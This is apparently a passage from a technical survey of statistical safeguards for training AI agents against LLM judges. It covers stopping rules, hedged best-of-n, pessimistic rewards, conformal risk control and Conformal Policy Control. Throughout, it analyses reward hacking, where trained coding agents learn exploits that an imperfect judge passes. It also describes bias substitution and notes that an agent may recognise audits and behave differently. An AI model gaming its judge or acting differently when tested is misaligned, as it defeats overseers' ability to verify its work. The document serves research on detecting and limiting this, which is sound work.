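| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly generated | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
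| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Some lost all or nearly all of the available reward, while others ended with more than they would have had without the rule. The paper recommends the method mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential. The result is early, and a language model can encounter far too many situations for anyone to calculate its visit frequencies exactly.

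### Can audits supply the angle?

If we again treat each of the coding agent's episodes as a single action, cos θ is the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores over all possible episodes, each counted equally. An angle of 30° corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. But an audit of the base policy measures a different correlation, the one used in Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared bound, where each episode is weighted by how often that policy produces it.

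The two correlations can differ widely. Suppose a bug has 1,000 possible patches and the base policy produces only 100 of them. Of these, 50 are sound and 50 are wrong, and the judge and the auditors agree on every one. The other 900 are all wrong, but the judge would pass 450 of them. An audit of the policy's patches would give an estimated angle of 0°, while the true correlation across all 1,000 is 0.23 and the true angle is 77°. Setting θ to zero makes the threshold zero, so the rule would let training continue as long as the judge's score rose.

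Smaller mistakes also void the guarantee. In the two-choice example, an assumed angle of 10° sets the threshold at 17% of the full rate. The rate along the boundary path is 24%, above the threshold, so training continues and the auditors' score falls to 65. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the score can drop as much as it would with no stopping rule.

They suggest estimating θ from the way the proxy was learned, or directly from expert judgement. A direct estimate for the coding agent would need a random sample of everything it could write. Nearly all of that is gibberish, so the sample would almost certainly contain no patch that either the judge or the auditors would pass, and the correlation would be undefined.

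An appendix describes a more practical use, in which the team collects better information about the true reward when a run reaches the threshold, gets a new proxy with a smaller angle, and continues training. The proof assumes a source that always supplies a valid limit on the new angle. If the team will be collecting human scores at that point anyway, it could use the audit-based stopping rule, which doesn't require an angle.

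### Stopping at the peak of a fitted curve

A team could also stop where earlier runs suggest that true quality peaks. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those, and measured how the large model's score changed. They then fitted curves for that score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Setting a curve's slope to zero gives the value of d at which the score peaks.

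| Method | Change in true reward | Peak at | Height of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | d(a − b·d) | d = a/2b | a²/4b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality.

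A good fit doesn't give a safe stopping point, because the peak is very sensitive to the constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 7.4 nats. If b is actually 10% higher, the peak is at 5.1 nats, and a team that stopped at 7.4 would have trained well past it. The fit also gives no probability of error for a new run. Using a curve from earlier runs means assuming that the new policy will find exploits at the same rate, and fitting a curve to the current run requires human scores from that run, which are audits. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Even at the true peak, exploitation has usually been growing for some time.

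The curves also didn't explain clearly how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. If M is the number of human comparisons, K the KL budget in nats and σ the standard deviation of true reward, then

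gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which determines how far comparisons carry over between prompts. The formula suggests a KL budget of roughly ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data term is 13.3 nats, and ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. Lowering p to 0.001 reduces the data term to 6.4 nats, so the budget depends heavily on p, which nobody measures directly.

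In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference, the predicted form explained 97–99% of the variation. But the theorem limits how much a policy can gain from its data, not how much it can lose. It also applies to reward models trained on comparisons, and a general language model prompted to act as a judge has no obvious M.

### Choosing how hard to select

With best-of-n, the team can adjust the amount of optimisation without retraining. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect proxy must eventually reduce true reward. It proposes hedging, or selecting less aggressively than would maximise the proxy score. One of its methods, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of attempts at random, and the HedgeTune algorithm searches for the best setting. In the paper's experiments, hedging did significantly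 better than ordinary best-of-n.

Suppose 50% of the coding agent's patches are sound, 49% are wrong and 1% are exploits. The judge gives them scores of 0.9, 0 and 1, respectively. Best-of-n picks an exploit whenever the n samples include one, so the chosen patch is sound with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

| Attempts (n) | Judge's average score | Sound patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 50% |
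| 4 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 93% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 37% |

The best choice is six attempts, but the team can't tell this from the judge's scores, which keep rising. To find the peak, the team needs labels that don't come from the judge, and the labelled patches must include some exploits. A sample of 100 patches has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case larger values of n would look harmless. The peak also moves with the exploit rate. If 5% of patches were exploits and 45% were wrong, the best n would be four. Hedging therefore makes good use of independent labels but can't replace them, and its setting is only as reliable as the sample used to choose it.

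### Lowering the reward where the judge is uncertain

A team can keep training but lower the reward wherever the judge might be wrong, an approach researchers call pessimism. A common version scores each output with several reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one formula that covers the usual ways of doing this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with a reward model trained on human preferences.) It represents the reward for an output as a distribution p of possible values r. An imagined adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the pessimistic reward:

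−β · ln E[e^(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can't change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score in the ensemble. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten judges give a patch 0.9 and two give it 0.1. The mean is 0.74 and the sample variance is 0.114.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
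| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.40 |

At small β, the approximation falls below every judge's score. The paper still recommends it as a default for small ensembles, because they give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

The paper proves the formula and its special cases, but reports no experiments. It uses the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, which it describes as a simplification. The formula implies that true reward is at least the pessimistic reward minus β times the KL divergence of the true distribution from p, but the team doesn't know that divergence. If all ten judges give an exploit 0.9 and its true score is 0, the variance is zero, so pessimism deducts nothing. The divergence is then infinite, so the lower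 limit guarantees nothing. Pessimism therefore misses shared errors like those in Zhou's experiment, where a model from another family accepted the same wrong answers.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, a method that needs only one reward model. It starts from each output's advantage, which is the output's score minus the average score of a group of outputs for the same prompt. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, so if the sign is wrong, the output's probability moves in the wrong direction. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model would have to change to flip each sign.

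A reward model typically turns an output into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer adds them up with learned weights. Let A be an output's advantage and D the distance between its features and the group's average features. Ono and colleagues prove that the sign can't flip if the final layer's weights change by less than

Δ = |A| / D

If we assume an error of size ε in those weights, an output's worst-case advantage is its original advantage multiplied by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is its radius. For example, two outputs with an advantage of 0.2 and feature distances of 1 and 4 have radii of 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.5 for the first output and −1 for the second, which is more unusual, so training now makes the second output less likely.

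This certificate covers only changes to the final layer. The paper also proves that Δ is never smaller than the corresponding estimate for changes to the whole model, so Δ can overstate a sign's robustness. A robust sign is guaranteed to be correct only if the true reward uses the same features, with weights within Δ of the learned ones, and the method does not test this. SignCert-PO sets ε from the data so that a chosen fraction of outputs gets negative weights, regardless of the judge's actual error.

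The remaining evidence is experimental. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a separate, stronger model preferred to a reference answer. Other defences include reward-model ensembles and two methods that keep training closer to familiar data or penalise uncertain rewards.

| Task and policy | Before training | Standard training | Best other defence | SignCert-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
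| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the best result in five of six settings, though several margins are small and some results for competing methods come from a single run. On instruction following, standard training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. With the smallest Pythia model, SignCert-PO also ended with a higher true reward than standard training would have reached if stopped at its peak.

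SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, however. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty weight to 0.001, true reward collapsed with SignCert-PO as well as with standard training. They also used the stronger model's preferences to choose every method's settings, so a team using SignCert-PO with a real judge would need independent labels to tune it.

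## Can conformal methods keep exploitation below a chosen rate?

Conformal methods use audited episodes to choose a setting, such as a confidence threshold, that should keep errors below a rate the team has chosen. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, but the simplest versions require the next episode to resemble the audited ones.

### Calibrating a threshold

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, bounds a new error by ranking it against earlier ones. Suppose auditors have scored 19 episodes and the team records the judge's error, T − H, on each. If the next episode comes from the same source, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/20. This bound requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, so the team doesn't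 need to know how the errors are distributed.

Conformal risk control extends this from ranks to average losses. Suppose the judge attaches a confidence to each pass, and the team releases only patches whose confidence is at least λ. The loss is 1 if the team releases a patch that an auditor would fail, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only remove patches, so it never increases the loss. With n audited episodes, the team picks the lowest λ for which

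(total loss on the audited episodes + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerance and B is the highest possible loss, here 1. B stands in for the next episode, whose loss nobody knows yet. In this invented calibration, the team has 199 audits and a tolerance of 5%.

| Threshold λ | Released patches that auditors fail | Calibrated rate | Clopper–Pearson 95% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 17 | 9.0% | 12.5% |
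| 0.7 | 12 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Conformal risk control gives a threshold of 0.8, but its guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. For a high-probability guarantee with δ = 5%, the team has to raise the threshold to 0.9, so it releases fewer good patches.

### Trusting a judge only when it is confident

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies a high-probability version of this idea to judges that pick the better of two answers. A verdict counts only if the judge's confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, people should agree with at least a share 1 − α of the verdicts that count.

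The method sets the threshold by starting near 1 and working down. At each value it computes an exact binomial upper limit on the rate of disagreement with humans, and it keeps the last value before that limit exceeds α. This is fixed-sequence testing, as in the audit-based stopping rule, so each test can use the full δ. For example, if 280 calibration cases lie above a threshold and both α and δ are 10%, the threshold passes with at most 21 disagreements, or 7.5%.

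The number of cases that get a verdict depends on how well the judge's confidence tracks human agreement. The judges' own probabilities were badly overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge a few preferences from one human annotator and ask for its verdict. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut the average difference between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

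Tests of the method used 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with 500 calibration cases and δ = 10%. A run succeeded if people agreed with at least the target share of accepted verdicts.

| Task and target agreement | Method | Cases judged | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, every case | 100% | 0% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, threshold set without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
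| Summaries, 90% | Three judges, full method | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat, 85% | GPT-4, every case | 100% | 0% |
| Chat, 85% | GPT-4, threshold set without a safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chat, 85% | Three judges, full method | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The success rates match the guaranteed 90%, and on chat the full method sent only 17.5% of its evaluations to GPT-4. The cases it declined were harder for people too: they agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on those cases and 90.2% of the time on the rest. The guarantee also held when the chatbots used for testing differed from those used for calibration. But the researchers split the chatbots at random, so neither group had been trained to please the judge more than the other.

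In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found the method much less reliable with other judges and data. They also trained a small network to produce a better confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many different selections of example preferences, and it learns to rank cases where the judge agrees with humans above cases where it doesn't. A theorem bounds the share of pairs that the network ranks wrongly on new data. The bound is the share of training pairs that the network fails to separate by a chosen margin, plus a penalty that shrinks with a wider margin and more training pairs. The theorem does not bound the rate at which people disagree with accepted verdicts.

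The table gives the percentage of successful runs at 85% target agreement and δ = 10%, so each entry should be about 90 or higher. Both sequences of judges end with GPT-OSS-120B.

| Data | From Llama3-8B: Jung's confidence | From Llama3-8B: learned confidence | From Mistral-7B: Jung's confidence | From Mistral-7B: learned confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 90.8 | 94.8 | 72.8 | 82.1 |
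| HH-RLHF | 46.9 | 51.6 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2 | 92.7 | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 73.6 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 64.3 |

The learned score helped in every setting, using about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset, but the success rate reached the stated 90% in only two of eight settings, even though nobody was optimising against the judges. Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed-sequence test doesn't require a steady rise. The first threshold at which true disagreement exceeds 15% has at most a 10% chance of passing, whatever happens at the other thresholds, so an uneven curve should reduce the number of cases judged without breaking the guarantee. A success rate of 43% suggests that something else in the procedure departed from the theorem, perhaps how it combined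 three judges or handled thresholds with few cases.

### One update breaks the calibration

Training makes episodes with higher judge scores more likely, so the next episode no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration episodes, and exchangeability fails.

In the filter example, an exploit that the 199 audits missed could become common during training. If the judge gives patches that use it a passing verdict with confidence 0.95, the filter, with its threshold of 0.8, releases all of them. Statisticians call this kind of change feedback covariate shift, because the policy that produces the new data was chosen using earlier data.

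### Reweighting old episodes

The team does know something about the change, because it has both policies. Importance weighting uses this to estimate a new policy's average loss from the old policy's episodes:

average loss under π = average under π₀ of [π(episode) / π₀(episode)] · loss

The ratio in brackets is the episode's weight. An exploit that makes up 0.1% of base episodes and 5% of the new policy's episodes gets a weight of 50.

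The estimate is right on average but can vary widely between samples. The true rate is 5%, but 61% of samples of 500 base episodes contain no exploit and give an estimate of zero. A sample with one exploit gives 50/500, or 10%.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the problem of finding a lower limit on a new policy's value, correct with a chosen probability, before anyone runs the policy. Philip Thomas and colleagues had addressed this problem in 2015. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they derived confidence bounds for weighted estimates with high variance and a large range, then searched for policies whose lower limit met a safety requirement. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, let a user set a limit on harmful behaviour and return a solution only when the evidence supports it.

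The difficulty is that this method needs a lot of data. With weights up to 50, the weighted loss has a range of 50 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,500 times as many audits, or about 1.5 million for a margin of 5 points. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses one of Thomas's bounds that also accounts for the measured variance, which helps when the weighted scores vary little. Even so, *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that a tight limit from this family of methods could require 10 million trajectories.

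Small changes in the probability of each action compound here too. If each of an episode's 200 actions is 5% more likely under the new policy than under the old one, the episode's weight is about 17,000.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at ICML 2026, turn the problem around. Instead of estimating the risk of whatever policy training produced, they limit how far the agent may move from a safe policy, and use audits of the safe policy to choose that limit. The method has six steps:

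1. Take a safe policy π₀ whose average loss is at most the tolerance α, and collect episodes from it with known losses.
2. Train an optimised policy π by any method.
3. For a cap β, give each output the smaller of π(output) and β · π₀(output), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β gives back the safe policy and a large one gives the optimised policy.
4. Reweight the calibration episodes to match the capped policy. Add an imaginary next episode with the highest possible weight and the highest possible loss.
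5. Start with a small β and raise it step by step. Stop when the weighted average loss exceeds α, and keep the last β that passed.
6. Sample from the capped policy by drawing an output from π and keeping it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π). If the output fails this random check, draw another.

In the simplest case, where all calibration episodes come from π₀, the test in step 5 is

(sum of weight · loss + highest weight · B) / (sum of weights + highest weight) ≤ α

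With every weight equal to 1, this is the conformal risk control formula from the filter example.

A higher β can raise or lower the average loss, depending on which outputs it favours. If the team tried every β and kept the boldest one that looked safe, it would run into the winner's curse again. Starting from the safe end and stopping at the first failure is more conservative, but it doesn't remove the problem completely, so the guarantee has an extra term.

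### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.6 limits the average loss L of the capped policy:

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

ε measures how unstable the choice of β is. It limits the average relative change in β when one calibration episode replaces another. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a maximum loss of 1, an instability of 0.1 raises the guaranteed limit to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, almost three times the tolerance the team asked for.

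The theorem also assumes that the safe policy meets the tolerance, that every output possible under one policy is possible under the others, and that at least the most cautious β passes the test. The team can check the last assumption directly. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over tasks and calibration samples.

The weights must also be exact. If several past policies produced the data, and each depended on earlier results, computing an exact weight requires summing over every possible order of the episodes. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the highest weight from a sample, but their theorem doesn't cover the resulting errors.

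### A cap on overcredit

Prinster and colleagues don't apply their method to LLM judges, and the application below is untested. The loss is 1 for an overcredited episode and 0 otherwise. The safe policy is the base policy, and the losses come from human audits.

Suppose the base policy uses an exploit once in 2,000 episodes and the trained policy uses it in half of its episodes. The judge passes every exploit, auditors fail every one, and there is no other overcredit. The team audits 1,000 base episodes and finds no overcredit, which has a 61% chance. With a 5% tolerance, the search goes as follows.

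| β | Highest ratio after rescaling | Calibrated overcredit rate | True overcredit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 26 | 51 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 27 | 53 | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| No cap | 1,000 | 67% | 50% |

The search stops at β = 26. The capped policy uses the exploit in 2.5% of episodes instead of 50%, even though the audits never found it. This happens because the imaginary overcredited episode in step 4 gains weight as the cap loosens.

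The sampler accepts every honest patch from the trained policy and 2.6% of the exploits. It keeps 51% of all attempts, so the agent needs about two attempts for each patch the team receives. The cap doesn't improve the judge or the trained policy. If the team removes the cap, the agent goes back to using the exploit half the time.

Rescaling raises the probability of everything that survives, so the calculation has to include it. In this example, rescaling nearly doubles the highest ratio, from 26 to 51.

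The choice of β can also be unstable. In the example, if a single audit had found the exploit, the search would have stopped at about β = 13 instead of 26. The theorem averages over such replacements, so this doesn't mean that ε is 1, but a team can't assume that ε is close to zero when the risk comes from rare exploits.

The judge gap never exceeds the overcredit rate, so a limit on overcredit also limits the gap. But in the earlier invented runs, the judge overcredits 8% of the base policy's episodes, so that policy isn't safe at a tolerance of 5%. The team would need a higher tolerance, a better judge or a different base policy.

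### The audit cost of the cap

A short calculation shows how many audits a cap requires. Call the highest ratio after rescaling C. It equals β if the cap removes hardly anything. When the audits find no overcredit, only the imaginary episode contributes a loss. The weights average 1 over the base policy's episodes, so if the sample is typical, n audits have a total weight of about n. The test becomes

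C / (n + C) ≤ 0.05

which requires n ≥ 19C. With 1,000 audits, the team can therefore allow a ratio of about 52. If the trained policy favours episodes that the audits missed, the observed weights average less than 1, and the method allows a lower ratio.

Capping the ratio at 52 keeps the KL divergence within ln 52, or about 4 nats. The cap still gives a limit at that divergence because it applies to every output separately, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives none.

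The same audits also support a high-probability guarantee that needs neither conformal weights nor a stability condition. If 1,000 audits of the base policy find no overcredit, its true rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. A policy that never makes any episode more than C times as likely as the base policy does can have at most C times that rate. With these 1,000 audits and a limit of 5%, C can be about 17. In general, a 5% limit requires roughly 60C audits instead of 19C. Only the base rate is uncertain, so the limit covers every policy within the cap at once, including one chosen after looking at the audits.

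| Highest ratio C | KL at most | Clean audits for 5% on average | Clean audits for 5% with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.7 nats | 38 | 120 |
| 10 | 2.3 nats | 190 | 600 |
| 52 | 4.0 nats | 990 | 3,100 |
| 22,000 | 10 nats | 418,000 | 1.3 million |

Best-of-n selection always satisfies such a cap, with C = n, so a team using it doesn't have to compute any likelihoods. If 1,000 audits of single attempts find no overcredited patches, a team that lets the judge pick the best of 16 can say with 95% confidence that at most 4.8% of the chosen patches are overcredited.

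The simple argument becomes much weaker once audits find some overcredit. If 600 audits find 12 overcredited episodes, the base rate could be as high as 3.2%, and the largest allowable ratio is about 1.6. The conformal method can do better here because it uses the actual weights of the overcredited episodes, so mistakes that training has made rarer count for less.

The last row of the table is the main obstacle for the coding agent, because small changes per token can easily add up to put the trained policy 10 nats from the base policy. If its typical episodes are all about 22,000 times as likely as under the base policy, then with a cap of 52 they can make up at most 0.24% of the capped policy's output. The guarantee would still hold, but the agent would lose nearly everything it learned. Training can be kept within a cap of about 50 over whole episodes, but this is much tighter than the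 limits developers usually apply. The method also needs the likelihoods of whole episodes and an unchanged mix of tasks.

### Tests of Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on problems where a program or an existing label supplies the loss. In the test most similar to training against a judge, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens. The test functions imitate the search for useful biological molecules, in which many sequences are infeasible. The model trained on the results of each round. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap let the team hold the infeasible share near a chosen level while the proposals still improved.

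Moderate control produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible ones. But this happened at tolerances above 0.6, where more than half of all proposals could fail. The result is useful for exploring molecules but doesn't show how much improvement would remain at a tolerance of 5%.

The other tests used tighter limits. In active learning, where a program chooses which examples to label next, the cap held the share of forbidden choices at the 20% target on three datasets while prediction error fell. In a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% limit, the optimiser stayed well below the limit with the cap and exceeded it without the cap at all three settings the researchers tried.

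A fourth test, on medical question answering, used a related method that adjusts a threshold, not the policy. The method removed claims with low confidence scores from answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply here because the share of false claims among the remaining claims can rise or fall as the threshold rises. The new method kept this share at or below the target at every level tested and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

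### From an average to a stated probability

A team making a single claim about one agent needs more than a guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a limit that holds with a stated probability in each round. It also replaces the rough weight estimates used in Conformal Policy Control.

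The method starts with a table that has a row for each policy and a column for each episode. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the episode's actions. The rows and columns are rescaled repeatedly until each adds up to 1. The last row then approximates the exact weights for the newest policy, without a sum over every possible order.

The approximation can be noticeably off. Suppose there are two episodes, one from the base policy and one from the new policy, and exactly one is an exploit. The base policy uses the exploit 1% of the time, and the new policy uses it 50% of the time. The exact probability that the exploit came from the new policy is 99%, but the rescaled table gives 91%. Guo and colleagues report small errors in their tests. They also prove, under conditions on how much the weights vary, that their upper bound on the estimate's variance is no higher than the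 bound for ordinary importance weighting.

To choose a policy, the method estimates the risk of each candidate setting on a fixed, finite list and adds the same safety margin to every estimate. The margin should cover the largest underestimate on the list with probability 1 − δ. The team can then choose any candidate whose estimate plus margin is below the tolerance, or fall back on the safe policy if none qualifies.

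This argument would hold for any amount of data if the team knew the right margin, but the method has to estimate it by simulation. It multiplies each episode's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, records the largest total error across the candidates, and repeats this many times. The simulated errors approach the real ones only as the number of rounds grows, and only if the policies stabilize in a particular way and every action keeps some minimum probability. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic, so the chance of failure in a finite run could be higher than δ, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much.

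This matters in practice when failures are rare. In the simplest case, with one candidate and equal weights, suppose 1,000 audits find no overcredit. At δ = 5%, the method's formula gives an upper limit of about 0.26%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.30%. If the true rate were just above 0.26%, 7% of audit samples, more than the 5% that δ allows, would find no overcredit and give a limit that is too low. The discrepancy is small here, but the exact limit avoids it and is just as easy to compute.

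Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, and report that it met its targets in practice.

| Task | Risk | Tolerance | δ | Does the policy learn from feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Missed cancers | 4% | 10% | Yes |
| Stock investment | Choosing the worst investment | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| SafetyBench questions | Errors among answered questions | 10% | 20% | No |
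| Medical answers | False claims among those kept | Several levels | 20% | No |

On the first three tasks, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared. On the fourth, the method that Prinster and colleagues had used for medical answers kept the average risk near the target but didn't reliably keep the risk below it on each split. An older high-probability method reliably stayed below the target but was much more conservative.

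The SafetyBench test was the only one that controlled a changing language model, and it used a sequence of checkpoints prepared in advance. The data collected in one round did not affect the next checkpoint, so there was no feedback covariate shift. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Prinster and colleagues tested a policy trained against an LLM judge.

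## Which assumptions do agent–judge loops break?

Every bound so far depends on assumptions, and training against a judge makes most of them less likely to hold. Some violations loosen a bound, perhaps until it is too loose to use, but it still holds with the stated probability. Other violations void the bound, so the stated probability no longer applies even though the team may compute the same reassuring number.

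| Assumption | Bounds that need it | How training breaks it | Effect | Repair and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's error rates stay the same | Corrections and estimates that reuse old labels | Training favours wrong work that the judge passes | Voids | New audits at each checkpoint, about 600 for a 5-point margin |
| The anchor judge errs independently | Claims based on agreement between the two judges | Outputs that fool one judge often fool another | Voids claims from agreement alone; widens bounds that use new audits | New audits, with less saving from the anchor |
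| Episode likelihoods are known, and the base policy can produce whatever the new one does | Importance weighting, Conformal Policy Control, KL and chi-squared bounds | Small changes multiply over long episodes; tools and websites change | Widens if likelihoods are exact; otherwise voids | A cap on whole episodes, which can remove most of what the agent learned |
| The judge, task mix and safe baseline stay fixed | Comparisons with the base policy; conformal methods | The team patches the judge, adds harder tasks or adopts a new baseline | Voids | New judge scores for old episodes (computing only); new audits for new tasks and baselines |
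| Audits stay outside the loop | All bounds from audits | The team chooses checkpoints and penalties by audit results | Voids | Separate audits that developers can't use, up to twice the work |
| The agent behaves the same in audits and in use | All claims about use | The agent may recognise a test | Voids, unless the team can limit recognition | Audits of ordinary episodes, chosen after they finish; hard to do before release |
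| Human labels are the truth | All bounds from audits | Training favours wrong work that auditors pass | Widens if the team can limit auditor error; otherwise voids | Second reviewers and planted faults, roughly twice the work |

### Fixing one bias can expose another

A frozen judge's error rates can change because the policy changes, as in the earlier example of the stale correction. Repairing the judge doesn't necessarily help. Suppose auditors find that it overrates long patches. The team subtracts a penalty for length, confirms on its stored audits that the bias is gone, and resumes training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a check can succeed even though the policy then learns to exploit another bias.

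In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained against a frozen reward model. The reward was the reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens, and there were four training runs at each of three values of λ.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
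| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But at the strongest penalty, open-ended accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, so a team that audited only multiple-choice questions would have missed this. Accuracy didn't fall in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the drop.

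Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and hedging makes answers longer. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the damage, because most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy, and the experiment didn't test whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on stated confidence. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy and one reward model.

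The paper also proves that no statistic computed from stored audit data can rule out this kind of failure, even if the data include the true quality of every output. In the proof, each output has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The uncorrected reward adds all three, the corrected reward leaves out length, and the true reward is quality alone. The features are uncorrelated in the stored data, so the correction removes the length bias without changing anything else.

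The outcome of training depends on how the features are correlated under the base policy. Let each feature have a standard deviation of 1, and let β be the weight of the KL penalty. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's average for any other feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length. With β = 1, four base policies give four outcomes:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
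| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The stored data are identical in all four cases, so every statistic computed from them is too. (The paper counts any change in an untargeted bias as substitution, even a fall, as in the third row. A length–confidence correlation of −0.5 would make confidence rise instead.)

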